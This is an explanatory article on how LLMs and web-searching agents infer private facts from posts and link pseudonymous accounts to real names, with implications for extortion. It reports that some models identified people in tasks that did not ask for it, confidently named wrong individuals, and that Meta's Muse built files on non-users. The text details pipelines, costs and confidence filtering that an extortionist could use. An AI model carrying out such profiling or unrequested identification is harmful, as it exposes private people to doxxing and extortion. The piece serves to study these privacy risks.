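# Large language models in deanonymisation and personalised extortion

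## Pseudonyms, extortion and what used to protect people

Deanonymisation means linking a text or online account that carries no real name to the person who wrote it, or to another account of the same person. Investigators have long done this by hand. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text that can summarise, compare and write prose, can now do much of this work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) concluded from their experiments in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a pseudonym no longer gives meaningful protection online. LLMs can also draft a message aimed at one particular reader. This could help with extortion, because someone who identifies an account's owner may also discover what that person would pay to keep quiet.

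### Anonymous and pseudonymous

An anonymous text has no name attached, while a pseudonymous account has a lasting name that is not its owner's real one. Someone who has posted under the same invented handle for six years is pseudonymous, even if the handle reveals nothing about them.

*Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011), a draft for the engineers who write internet standards, defines anonymity as not being identifiable within a set of people, called the anonymity set. By this definition, anonymity is a matter of degree, since a person may be hidden among three million others or among four, depending on what the attacker knows.

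This is why a lasting name is riskier than no name. An unsigned post reveals a detail or two, but six years of posts under one handle link hundreds of details, each of which can narrow the set of people who could have written them. Starting again under a new name doesn't always help. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, give the example of Alice, whose film-viewing history somebody has tied to her real name. If she opens a new account as "Ecila", anything non-trivial she writes there about those films will lead back to her.

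### Why a few details are enough

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used summaries of the 1990 US census to produce the best-known figure in this field. She estimated that 87% of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million, were probably the only people with their combination of five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and full date of birth.

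*Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (Cook, 2018) assumes a life expectancy of 78 years, which gives 78 × 365 possible birth dates and, with two sexes, 56,940 combinations. An average ZIP code has about 9,330 residents, so most combinations match nobody and many of the rest match only one person. People are also easier to identify if they have a rare value, or ordinary values that rarely occur together. Sweeney found one Illinois ZIP code, largely a retirement community, where fewer than twelve people were under 65, and another with only two black women.

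The 87% figure is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the analysis and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap, but suspected that it came partly from the coarse age bands in the 1990 ZIP code tables. His figures are better to use because he published his method in enough detail for others to repeat it, but people still quote the 87%, including Lermen and colleagues.

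Golle's method also makes the answer easy to explain. The typical American under fifty belonged to a group of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth. If their birthdays fall at random over 365 days, the chance that nobody else in the group shares a given member's birthday is (364/365)^199, or about 58%. Golle found that only 0.2% of the population was unique when year of birth replaced the full date. A forum user who mentions being 34 therefore reveals far less than one who also thanks people for birthday wishes.

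An identifying detail is a fact that doesn't name anyone by itself but narrows down who a person could be when combined with other facts. Researchers also use the terms quasi-identifiers and micro-data. These details need not be demographic. Lermen and colleagues give the example of a person who never capitalises sentences.

People are even easier to single out by their movements. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) reports that four points, each an antenna and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million people in fifteen months of phone records. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues) reports that four points singled out 90% of 1.1 million shoppers in their card records.

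Critics replied that such figures are an artefact of small datasets. El Emam, for example, put the share of people who could be singled out at about 1% for a dataset of about 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested his method on their own phone dataset. The method assumes that everybody who is not unique matches exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true share was about 70%. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. They could prove only a lower bound of 22%, which is still far above 1%.

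To name someone from a unique set of details, an attacker needs a second list that contains both the details and the names. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. She could then use it to restore the names to hospital records that still included ZIP code, birth date and sex. She later tried this on volunteers who had put their DNA data online without their names. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 of the volunteers had given all three details and that her team, with public records to search, could name only 241 of them (42%).

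Later researchers modelled their work on an attack that used film ratings. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each person had rated only a tiny share of the films, so most subscribers' records were not close to any other in the set. Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote a program that scored every record against a few ratings the attacker already knew, gave rare films more weight than popular ones, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second best. In simulations, eight ratings (two of them possibly wrong) with dates up to fourteen days out were enough to identify 99% of subscribers, and two ratings with dates within three days were enough for 68%. The researchers also tested the program on real profiles from IMDb, a public film site where people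 often rate under their own names. IMDb restricts automated collection, so they tried only a few dozen users. They matched two, both by an enormous margin, and called the result a proof of concept. One of the matched records contained strong opinions on political and religious films that its owner had kept off IMDb.

### Practical obscurity

None of this did much harm to ordinary forum accounts. The Netflix attack compares rows of a table, each with a film, a rating and a date, whereas forum posts are free text. An attacker would first have to read the posts and note down, for example, that the author has a twin sister, works nights and left Leeds in 2019. They would then need a list of named people with the same details, which nobody keeps. According to Lermen and colleagues, an attacker needed either structured data that an algorithm could match or a great deal of work by skilled investigators,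 who saved that effort for high-value targets. Researchers did expose posters on Economics Job Market Rumors, a gossip board for academic economists, in bulk, but they did it through a flaw in how the site generated usernames, which let them recover the internet addresses behind 66% of posts.

This kind of protection is called practical obscurity, a term from the 1989 US Supreme Court case *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists wanted the FBI's rap sheet, its compiled criminal record, on a man called Charles Medico. They argued that he had almost no privacy interest in it because the events on such a sheet were already public. The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary kept in one place. The government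 had used the phrase "practical obscurity" for what Medico stood to lose. Advocates of open records were unhappy with the ruling. Davis (2001), the director of a freedom-of-information centre, argued in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* for rethinking a doctrine that can turn public records into private ones.

The idea describes much of daily life online. Hartzog and Selinger (2013), in *Obscurity*, define it as the partial safety of information that is hard to find or understand, because the effort deters everyone except determined searchers. They list pseudonyms among the sources of obscurity, along with privacy settings and invisibility to search engines. Their example was Facebook's new search tool, which the company defended on the grounds that people could search only for what they could already see. That was true, but Hartzog and Selinger considered it irrelevant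 because a tool can destroy obscurity without giving anyone access to new information.

LLMs raise the same problem for pseudonyms. Lermen and colleagues say that LLMs pick up the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but the price fell to between one and four dollars a profile in their experiments with a model that searches the web. If practical obscurity protected people by making searches expensive, this lower price threatens that protection.

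### What an extortionist has to do

Extortion means demanding money or something else of value under threat of harm. In data extortion, the criminal steals data and demands payment not to publish it. Ransomware, in the strict sense, locks the victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for the key. Financial sextortion is a demand for money under threat of sharing sexual images, real or fabricated. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion of all kinds in 2025, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

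Extorting a stranger over a pseudonymous account takes six steps: choosing a target, identifying the person, finding something to threaten them with, making contact, negotiating and collecting the money. The order can vary. The compromising material is often public from the start, as when a man writes frankly about his affair under an invented handle, but an extortionist can't use it until someone identifies the author. In data extortion against a company, by contrast, identifying the target is trivial and the hard part is getting the files.

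Evidence that one of these steps works doesn't show that the others would. Lermen and colleagues tested identification, but not whether anybody would answer a threat or pay. If each of the six steps worked half the time, independently of the others, fewer than two attempts in a hundred would end in a payment. A criminal could make up for poor odds with many cheap attempts, but only if every step is cheap, and a model that identifies people for a few dollars does not by itself get money past a bank's fraud checks. Likewise, a payment to a criminal who used an LLM doesn't show that the LLM helped with every step, since the criminal may have used it only to polish the English.

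### Precision, recall and abstention

Researchers usually score identification by precision, the share of named owners that are correct, and recall, the share of all accounts whose owners are correctly named. Suppose a program tries to match 100 pseudonymous accounts to a candidate pool that includes all their owners. It names an owner for 40 accounts and abstains, giving no answer, for the other 60. If 36 of the 40 names are right, precision is 90% and recall is 36%.

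Precision is the share of guesses that are right, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable people whom the program correctly finds, here 36 out of 100, or 36%. Each number is misleading without the other. For example, a program that makes one guess and gets it right has a precision of 100% but has found only one person.

Precision and recall trade off against each other, because a program that abstains less finds more people but makes more mistakes. If the same program abstained less and answered for 80 accounts, getting 56 right, its recall would rise to 56% and its precision would fall to 70%. To compare methods fairly, researchers therefore fix the precision and report the recall at that level. "Recall at 90% precision" is the share of people a method finds when it answers as often as it can while keeping 90% of its answers correct. Sweeney's search for the DNA volunteers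 had a precision of about 97%, the share of her names that the project holding their data confirmed after allowing for nicknames. Her recall was about 40% if all 579 volunteers are counted as findable.

That last condition matters a good deal outside the laboratory. All 100 owners in the example were in the pool. If we add 900 accounts whose owners are not in it, the base rate, which is the share of accounts with a true match to find, falls from 100% to 10%. If the cautious version of the program wrongly names somebody for 2% of the added accounts, it makes 18 more mistakes. Its recall is still 36%, but only 36 of its 58 answers are now right, so its precision falls from 90% to 62%.

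## Inferring private facts from ordinary posts

LLMs can now carry out the first step in identifying a pseudonymous author, which is to read the posts and note what they reveal about the writer. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for deducing a private fact that the writer never stated, such as a home town or an income.

Here is an invented forum comment: "Legged it down the gennel and still missed my tram to work. Haven't run like that since they let us into school early to watch England lose to Brazil, last year of juniors."

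The writer's city and age can be inferred even though the post states neither. "Gennel", meaning an alley, is a word used mostly in and around Sheffield; people in Leeds or Manchester would more likely say "ginnel". The tram points to Sheffield itself, which has the only tram network in that area. The school memory gives the writer's age. England's 2002 World Cup quarter-final defeat to Brazil kicked off at 7.30 on a Friday morning in Britain, so some schools opened early. Children in the last year of junior school are ten or eleven, so the writer was born between September 1990 and August 1991 and is 35 or 36 in late 2026.

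These inferences are uncertain, since the writer may have grown up in Sheffield and now catch a tram in Nottingham. Still, two sentences about being late for work are enough for a stranger to work out the writer's probable city and age. The steps take little cleverness but a lot of local knowledge, which gives an LLM the advantage because few people know both Sheffield slang and Melbourne's traffic rules. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a commuter complains about waiting for a hook turn, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, names Melbourne, the city best known for that manoeuvre.

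### Inference and memory

People often confuse inference with memorisation, in which a model recites private details, such as a phone number, from its training text. Memorisation can only expose people whose details were in that text. Inference can work on any post, even one written an hour ago, because the model combines the post with general knowledge, such as where people say "gennel". Deleting a person's data from the training text would stop a model from reciting it but would not prevent inference. Researchers have paid much more attention to memorisation. The survey *Position* (2025) puts indirect attribute inference at only 5.8% of published work.

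Staab and colleagues used old Reddit comments that might have been in the models' training data, so they had to rule out memorisation. They gave the models the openings of 720 of the longer comments and asked for the rest. When they read the closest matches by hand, they found two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme. They could not run this check on Anthropic's Claude models, and it would catch only near-verbatim recall, but it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results.

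### Tests on real and simulated Reddit users

"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" (Staab et al., 2023) was the first systematic test of whether these models can infer private facts from ordinary posts. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from forums where people tend to mention personal matters. Two of them read the profiles and recorded what they could find out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, current location, place of birth and income. They then gave nine models the same comments and asked for three guesses at each attribute, starting with the most likely. Top-1 accuracy is the share of facts for which the first guess was right, and top-3 accuracy is the share for which any of the three was.

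GPT-4 did best, with a top-1 accuracy of 85.5% and a top-3 accuracy of 95.2%. Its first guess was right for 98% of the labels on sex, 86% on location, 78% on age and 63% on income. Under the fairly strict scoring, an age guess had to be within five years, and "Ohio" did not count as correct for someone in Cleveland. The models also had less information than the labellers, who could see which forum a comment came from and use a search engine for hard cases.

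The labelling took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Staab and colleagues call the model 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster, but the speed figure compares one person with a script that ran eight requests at once. Running one request at a time, the model would have been about thirty times faster.

GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy covers only facts that a careful human reader could also work out. With 520 people and eight attributes, there were 4,160 facts to find. The labellers recorded 1,184 of them and were sure enough of 1,066, about a quarter of the total, to use them in the test. Nobody measured how GPT-4 did on the rest. On the other hand, most of these profiles held only a handful of comments, so the models had little to work with.

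Staab and colleagues did not publish their data because it described real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote 300 invented profiles, each with the same eight attributes and a writing style. LLMs playing these characters then argued with one another in 103 simulated threads, under instructions to hint at their background without stating it. A person reviewed all 7,823 comments and marked which facts a reader could infer. In a separate study, 40 people tried to tell these comments from real Reddit comments and were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

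GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, the best of 18 models but about ten points below its score on real users. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop to real people often simply stating their age or city. An advantage of SynthPAI is that the correct answers are known, because the profiles were written before the comments. But an LLM wrote the comments, so a character with a low income will drop the hints that a model associates with low incomes, and another model may detect those more easily than the hints real people drop.

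### Profiling with four agents

Both tests asked for eight fixed attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system built to collect any personal fact. It consists of four LLM agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, often with tools. A Strategist decides what to do next. A Retriever downloads the target's posts, ten at a time. An Extractor records each personal fact with its supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A Summarizer merges the new facts into the profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions. They repeat this until no posts are left.

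Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had posted an average of 857 times in five months, and collected an average of 86 facts about each. To measure accuracy, they used 220 Twitter users whose identities they knew: the 100 most-followed individuals, 20 privacy researchers and 100 PhD students. They masked names, places, organisations and numbers in the tweets. Between 82% and 91% of the inferred facts were correct, depending on the model and the group. With GPT-4, a profile cost $0.59 and took 30 seconds, compared with about an hour for a person.

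AutoProfiler's four agents may matter less than the model they run on. Du and colleagues found that AutoProfiler beat a single prompt to GPT-4 on every attribute in SynthPAI, some by a wide margin (95% against 74% for occupation). But when *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the newer GPT-4o and more lenient scoring, the single prompt scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. If that holds generally, an attacker needs only a chatbot and a copy of the posts.

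### Checking the answers

Much of this work counts an inference as correct if it matches a human reader's label. Staab and colleagues did not ask the Reddit users whether the labels were true, but they had a second person relabel about a quarter of the data. Where both labellers were reasonably sure, they agreed on 222 of 246 facts and strongly disagreed on seven. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of the agreed labels, so some of its apparent mistakes were probably the labellers'. Agreed labels can still be wrong, because two people and a model may all assume that a nurse is a woman. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) likewise checked GPT-5 against 120 hand-labelled profiles on X, formerly Twitter.

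Tests are more convincing when they check inferences against what users declared about themselves. Khan and colleagues used 208 real Reddit users who had put their age and sex in the short tags beside their usernames, and removed comments that stated either fact. GPT-4o got 92% of the answers right with a single prompt. The researchers' own system traces each answer to particular posts, and its typical inference rested on about 3% of a user's posts.

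Age and sex are arguably easy to guess. Sex has two values here, so random guessing is right half the time on average, and two different guesses always include the correct answer. Top-3 scoring is lenient in other ways too. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), the guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain count as a success for someone in Qatar.

This objection seriously weakens some results. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 only the handles of 1,384 X users who had answered a survey in 2018. The models looked up the accounts and guessed age, sex, class and politics. All but one of the accuracy scores were above 50%, which the researchers call well above chance. But the median participant was 33 and one of the four age groups ran from 25 to 64, while "middle class"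 combined three of the survey's five classes. A program that always answered "25 to 64, middle class" would probably also have scored above 50% on age and class.

Guessing from averages can't explain how accurately GPT-4 inferred location. Staab and colleagues let the models name any place in the world, and GPT-4 was right 86% of the time. It still got 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had masked place names, so it wasn't simply copying them out.

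Newer models are still better at inferring some kinds of personal facts than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking produced about people from their chatbot prompts. It found that 86% of the outputs on interests scored highly, compared with 67% on current residence and only 45% on family composition. Someone trying to find a person would care most about residence and family.

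### Where a photograph was taken

Many models also accept images, and they can guess a location from a shopfront, a road marking or a type of tree. Researchers measure how far each guess is from the true location, called the distance error, and count how many guesses fall within a given radius. *VeilLens* (2026), a study of ways to protect photos, uses radii of 0.5 km for a block, 1 km for a street, 5 km for a neighbourhood, 10 km for a city and 100 km for a region. It tests 500 dashcam images from 18 European cities and counts any guess within 10 km as a privacy failure.

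How accurately a model can tell where a photo was taken depends heavily on the photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed 60% of the images in one collection within 1 km of their true location, but only 12.5% of those in another. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on both, with 48% and 9.8%. These models are more than a year old, so the figures may understate what an attacker can do now.

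Street scenes are also an easy test because they are full of clues. *VeilLens* argues that ordinary shared photos contain the same kinds of clue, though a kitchen photo surely has fewer. A correct location may also reveal little about a photo's owner, since a beach photo may show only where they went on holiday, but ten photos from the same few streets reveal much more.

### From a profile to a name

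An inferred fact is not an identity. Knowing that someone is a 35-year-old from Sheffield leaves thousands of candidates.

Du and colleagues reported naming people with an accuracy of 85% to 92% for the five older models they tested and 95% for GPT-5, but their targets were the 100 most-followed individuals on Twitter. They gave each inferred profile to GPT-4, told it that the person was a well-known public figure, and asked for the name. This method relies on memory as well as inference, because the training text contains a lot about celebrities, so it would not work on private individuals.

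For ordinary people, Du and colleagues did the linking by hand, choosing not to automate it partly for ethical reasons. They took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifying and entered the inferred facts into the search filters of LinkedIn, where people use their real names. Each search left one to five candidates. Only one user had a single match, based on location, occupation, education and gender. That candidate's age and language also fitted, but nobody confirmed the match with the user. In a further search on a few users from each level of activity, those with fewer than 300 comments still had about 88 possible LinkedIn matches, while those with more than 800 had about ten.

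They also noticed that Reddit users who revealed more sensitive information, such as illness or family trouble, tended to reveal less that could identify them, and vice versa. This matters because extortion requires both a secret and a name.

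## Agents that search the web for the person behind a text

In the AutoProfiler study, researchers typed the facts the system had inferred into LinkedIn's search filters by hand. An LLM agent with a web search tool can do the searching too.

The invented Sheffield commuter might also have posted about teaching music at a secondary school and coming third in a small half-marathon in 2023. The agent first condenses the posts into a short profile: mid-thirties, Sheffield, music teacher, runner. It then searches for half-marathons near Sheffield that year and opens the results pages, which list names, finishing positions and age categories. Perhaps a dozen runners fit the profile. Another search finds a school newsletter congratulating one of them, a member of the music department, on her race. The agent checks these pages against the profile for contradictions, such as the wrong age category,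 then either proposes her name with a confidence rating or abstains.

An agent doesn't need a ready-made list of named people and their details, because it can compile a short one for each target from the pages it finds.

### Scientists in a published dataset

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. An AI program conducted the interviews, and it asked 125 of the participants, all scientists, about a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, but these answers could still identify the scientists, because scientists publish their projects under their own names.

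In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for matching papers and rated each one from "very low" to "very high", with short notes on what matched and what didn't. Li repeated the search until no new "very high" matches appeared. Seven interviews had such a match, and Li accepted six after comparing the papers with the transcripts. The seventh scientist's paper was probably still under review, though the agent had found earlier papers by much the same team. Processing each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

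Some of the six matched works were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates for the participant's identity. Participants still had reason to worry about being named, because some had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their technical skills or described uses of AI that may have broken their institution's rules. When Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

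Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed 11 names and refused or abstained on the other 22. Lermen's team accepted nine of the names and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Nobody asked the scientists whether the matches were right, and someone checking only for consistency could accept the wrong researcher if that person had a similar job and worked on a similar problem. Wen and Li (2026) had the same limitation in *AGENTDOXX* with their 43 probable matches among all 1,250 interviews.

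### Tests with known answers

To measure how often an agent is right, researchers need profiles whose owners they already know. Lermen and colleagues used the accounts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public bio. An LLM summarised each person's posts into a profile and removed the person's name, handles, personal web addresses and links to their own code. It left in employers, universities, interests and the names of people the person knew. The agent then had to work out the person's name from the profile by searching the web.

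The agent named the right person for 226 of the 338 users and the wrong person for 25, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. It abstained on 86, and the published counts leave one user unaccounted for. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, recall was between 25% and 52% and precision between 72% and 90%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding, and a profile that still names a former business partner is easier to identify than one written by someone careful. The test also can't show how the agent succeeded. The agent may have found the person by searching, the model may have recognised a well-known programmer from its training text, or the search engine may have been mostly responsible for the match.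 Each run also gives only one precision figure and one recall figure, with no way to trade one off against the other. Partly for these reasons, the researchers built a separate, staged matching method.

Wen and Li designed AgentDoxx to measure how much web search helps to identify the person behind a text. They started with people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and had linked to pages about themselves. One LLM extracted facts about each person from those pages. Another wrote an invented interview, modelled on Anthropic's, in which someone with those facts answers eight questions about using AI at work. It was told to hint at identifying facts without stating them, and reviewers checked for any it had stated. The interviews stated 31% of the extracted facts and implied 22%. Thirty people tried to tell a sample of the 822 interviews from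 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The test covered 15 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, with or without web search. Wen and Li blocked all results from r/IAmA so the agents could not simply look up the original introductions. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. More reasoning helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.9% without any reasoning, taking 13 seconds per interview, and 48.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

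The scoring was generous in two ways. An answer could contain several names and counted as correct if any of them was right. A name also counted as a match if it scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of spelling similarity that runs from 0 to 1, on which "John Stone" scores 0.88 against "John Smith". The loose spelling rule probably made little difference, because few wrong guesses will share a first name with the right person.

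Journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors and actors made up 469 of the 822 people interviewed, and all of them had chosen to publicise themselves.

### Discovering a name and confirming one

Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training. The older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%.

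An agent that searches can therefore find the correct name in two ways. Suppose an interviewee describes directing a documentary about lighthouse keepers. The model may already associate such a film with a particular director and search for that name to check it, which Wen and Li call corroboration. Or it may start without a name, search for documentaries about lighthouse keepers and find the director on a film festival's website, which they call discovery. They counted a case as corroboration if the agent searched for the name before any result had contained it, because the name must then have come from the model.

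For Kimi K3, corroboration accounted for 22.4% of all interviews and discovery for 19.1%, while GLM-5.3 Flash split almost evenly between the two. Discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration for Google's two Gemini models and for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting. Wen and Li checked the distinction by rerunning the two open-weight models without search. The models were still right about 80% of the time where they had corroborated a name in the original run, but where they had discovered it, Kimi K3 was right 25% of the time and GLM-5.3 Flash 18%. The timing rule is therefore imperfect, but it does separate two routes to a name.

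Corroboration works only on people prominent enough for the model to have learned about them from its training text, such as a filmmaker with reviews. Only discovery can expose an ordinary forum user, and it depends on a web page connecting the person's name to what they wrote about.

Most failures also happen at the step of finding that page. When the right person appeared in the search results, the agents named them 91% of the time on average, and more than 88% of the time in every configuration except the one using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (80%). But even the most successful configuration brought up the right person in only 53.3% of the interviews. The 91% overstates how well agents read the results, because a model that already had the right name and searched for it would nearly always bring up a page about that person.

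Some professions were much easier to identify than others. Counting only confident answers, the average configuration correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li point out that universities and journals index a professor's affiliation, field and publications, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. The test may also account for some of the gap. The actors' interviews contained only about a quarter of the facts collected about them, compared with 44% for the journalists, perhaps because a conversation about AI at work rarely covers film roles.

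### How far to trust a confident answer

Across the six strongest agent configurations that could search the web, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right. Keeping only the names that a model had itself rated "High" or "Very High" raised that share to between 89% and 97%.

The filter removes some correct answers, but fewer than one might expect. Kimi K3 named the right person in about 48% of interviews when every guess counted, and in 39.4% when only its confident answers counted. This matters more to an extortionist than overall accuracy, because someone with a thousand profiles can discard the doubtful names and act on the rest without checking each match by hand as Li did.

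However, the confidence labels don't mean the same thing across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it answered "Very High" but only 44% of the time when it answered "High". Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident, and the precision of its "Very High" answers fell from 99% to 55%. Wen and Li had profiles with known answers to test on. An attacker without them has no easy way to know which labels to trust.

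When the right person was in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific, wrong individual 81.6% of the time. A threat based on such a match would reach a stranger who did not write the text.

### Film ratings, old searches and chat logs

Interviews are unusually rich in professional detail, but agents have also been tested on other records. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the Netflix ratings to test OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, which were given general instructions in plain language and no purpose-built matching program. Each agent received a few of a subscriber's ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates, and had to find that subscriber among 1,000.

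With eight ratings, the agents and Narayanan and Shmatikov's original matching method all got at least 97% right. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2% and the original method 56.0%, or 60.2% when its date tolerance matched the errors in the data. Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, and its results varied a lot between samples. The pool of 1,000 was also far smaller than the full dataset. The result mainly shows that an agent can now do what Narayanan and Shmatikov had to work out and program themselves, without a specialist's help.

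Ko and colleagues also used the search logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006, with users' names replaced by numbers. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names and chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access named the person behind ten of these, and the researchers supported each identification with public evidence. The result shows that searches from twenty years ago can still lead to a person, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed on a typical history, because the researchers picked the most promising ones.

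Du and colleagues noticed that Reddit users who shared secrets tended to be harder to identify. Search logs lack this partial protection. People don't usually edit their searches with readers in mind, so the same log can contain a person's street, employer, debts and illnesses.

Chat logs contain more context than search logs because people answer the assistant's follow-up questions. Ko and colleagues selected 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions logged within their own group, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. The agent identified one person. The researchers could check the name against the group's membership, since at most twelve people could have written the logs. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the author down to a broad category of people.

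### Identification that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the agent's task was to find a person. Ko and colleagues also tested what agents do when the user wants something else. Their benchmark, InferLink, consists of pairs of small invented tables, one of which is anonymised. Each table lists ten people, and exactly one person appears in both. In one case the tables cover customers' purchases and product reviews, and the user asks whether customers who write more reviews also spend more.

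Claude 4.5 identified the person who appeared in both tables in 70% to 80% of these harmless tasks, depending on the kind of clue that linked the tables. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 25% to 50%, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. When the user asked outright for anyone in both tables, GPT-5 succeeded in 80% to 90% of tasks and Claude 4.5 in 85% to 100%.

Matching people between two tables of ten is easy, so InferLink measures models' tendency to link people more than their ability to do so. Comparing reviews with spending does not seem to require joining the tables person by person, since GPT-5 completed 82% to 92% of the harmless tasks while rarely linking anyone. Claude 4.5 completed more of them, 92% to 100%, so linking may have helped a little. Adding an instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's linking in the harmless tasks from 77% to 7% and GPT-5's from 13% to zero, and lowered their completion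 rates by 5 and 10 percentage points respectively.

### Meta's Muse

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal AI agent called Muse in September 2026. The news outlet Hunterbrook tested it for two days, according to *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником*, a report on the Russian security site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026). The journalists asked Muse to find members of particular groups, including undocumented immigrants, serving US sailors and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Each request returned between 10 and 100 accounts, in some cases with a full name or an employer.

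They also tested Muse on pseudonymous accounts. It named one person whom the press had left unnamed for fear of harassment, linked several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner, and connected a private Instagram profile to a real person through the username and public web pages. It refused some requests because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but did so inconsistently.

Antipov reports these individual successes without counting failures or wrong names, so the test doesn't measure precision or recall. Muse also had information that a stranger's writing doesn't provide, such as the current and former usernames on an account. More importantly, Meta gives the public no general tool for searching posts on Facebook and Instagram, so other companies' assistants can't run the same searches.

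Other reports about Muse concern people whose names it already has. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions and found that every hour it updates files on its users and on the people who appear in their chats and emails, including people who have never used Muse. The files cover shared interests, disputes and "tensions and alliances". Meta did not dispute this, and said users control what Muse can see and can tell it to forget things. In November, Montana's attorney general was leading a multi-state investigation into reports that Muse had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

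## Matching accounts in bulk

An agent that searches the web works on one person at a time and can find only what the search engine returns. Someone with two large collections of profiles, such as forum accounts and LinkedIn pages, can compare them directly. Lermen and colleagues built a system that does this.

The system takes one profile, called the query, and a pool of candidates. It either picks the candidate most likely to be the same person or abstains. Attackers could start from a pseudonymous account and look for its owner among named people, or start from a named person and look for that person's pseudonymous account. The second approach would suit an extortionist who begins with people who can afford to pay.

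### One match in four stages

Suppose the invented Sheffield music teacher gave up her first Reddit account in 2022 and opened another under a new name in 2023. An attacker has the comments from the old account and from 10,000 candidate accounts, including her new one.

Lermen and colleagues call the first stage Extract. One model reads each account's comments and discards those that reveal nothing about the writer or repeat something already known. Another condenses the rest into a list of distinctive traits that are likely to last, so hundreds of comments become a few lines. The old account's list contains Sheffield, secondary-school music teacher, half-marathon runner, cornet player, greyhound owner and coeliac. The new account's list contains Sheffield, teacher, two greyhounds, gluten-free baking and an allotment.

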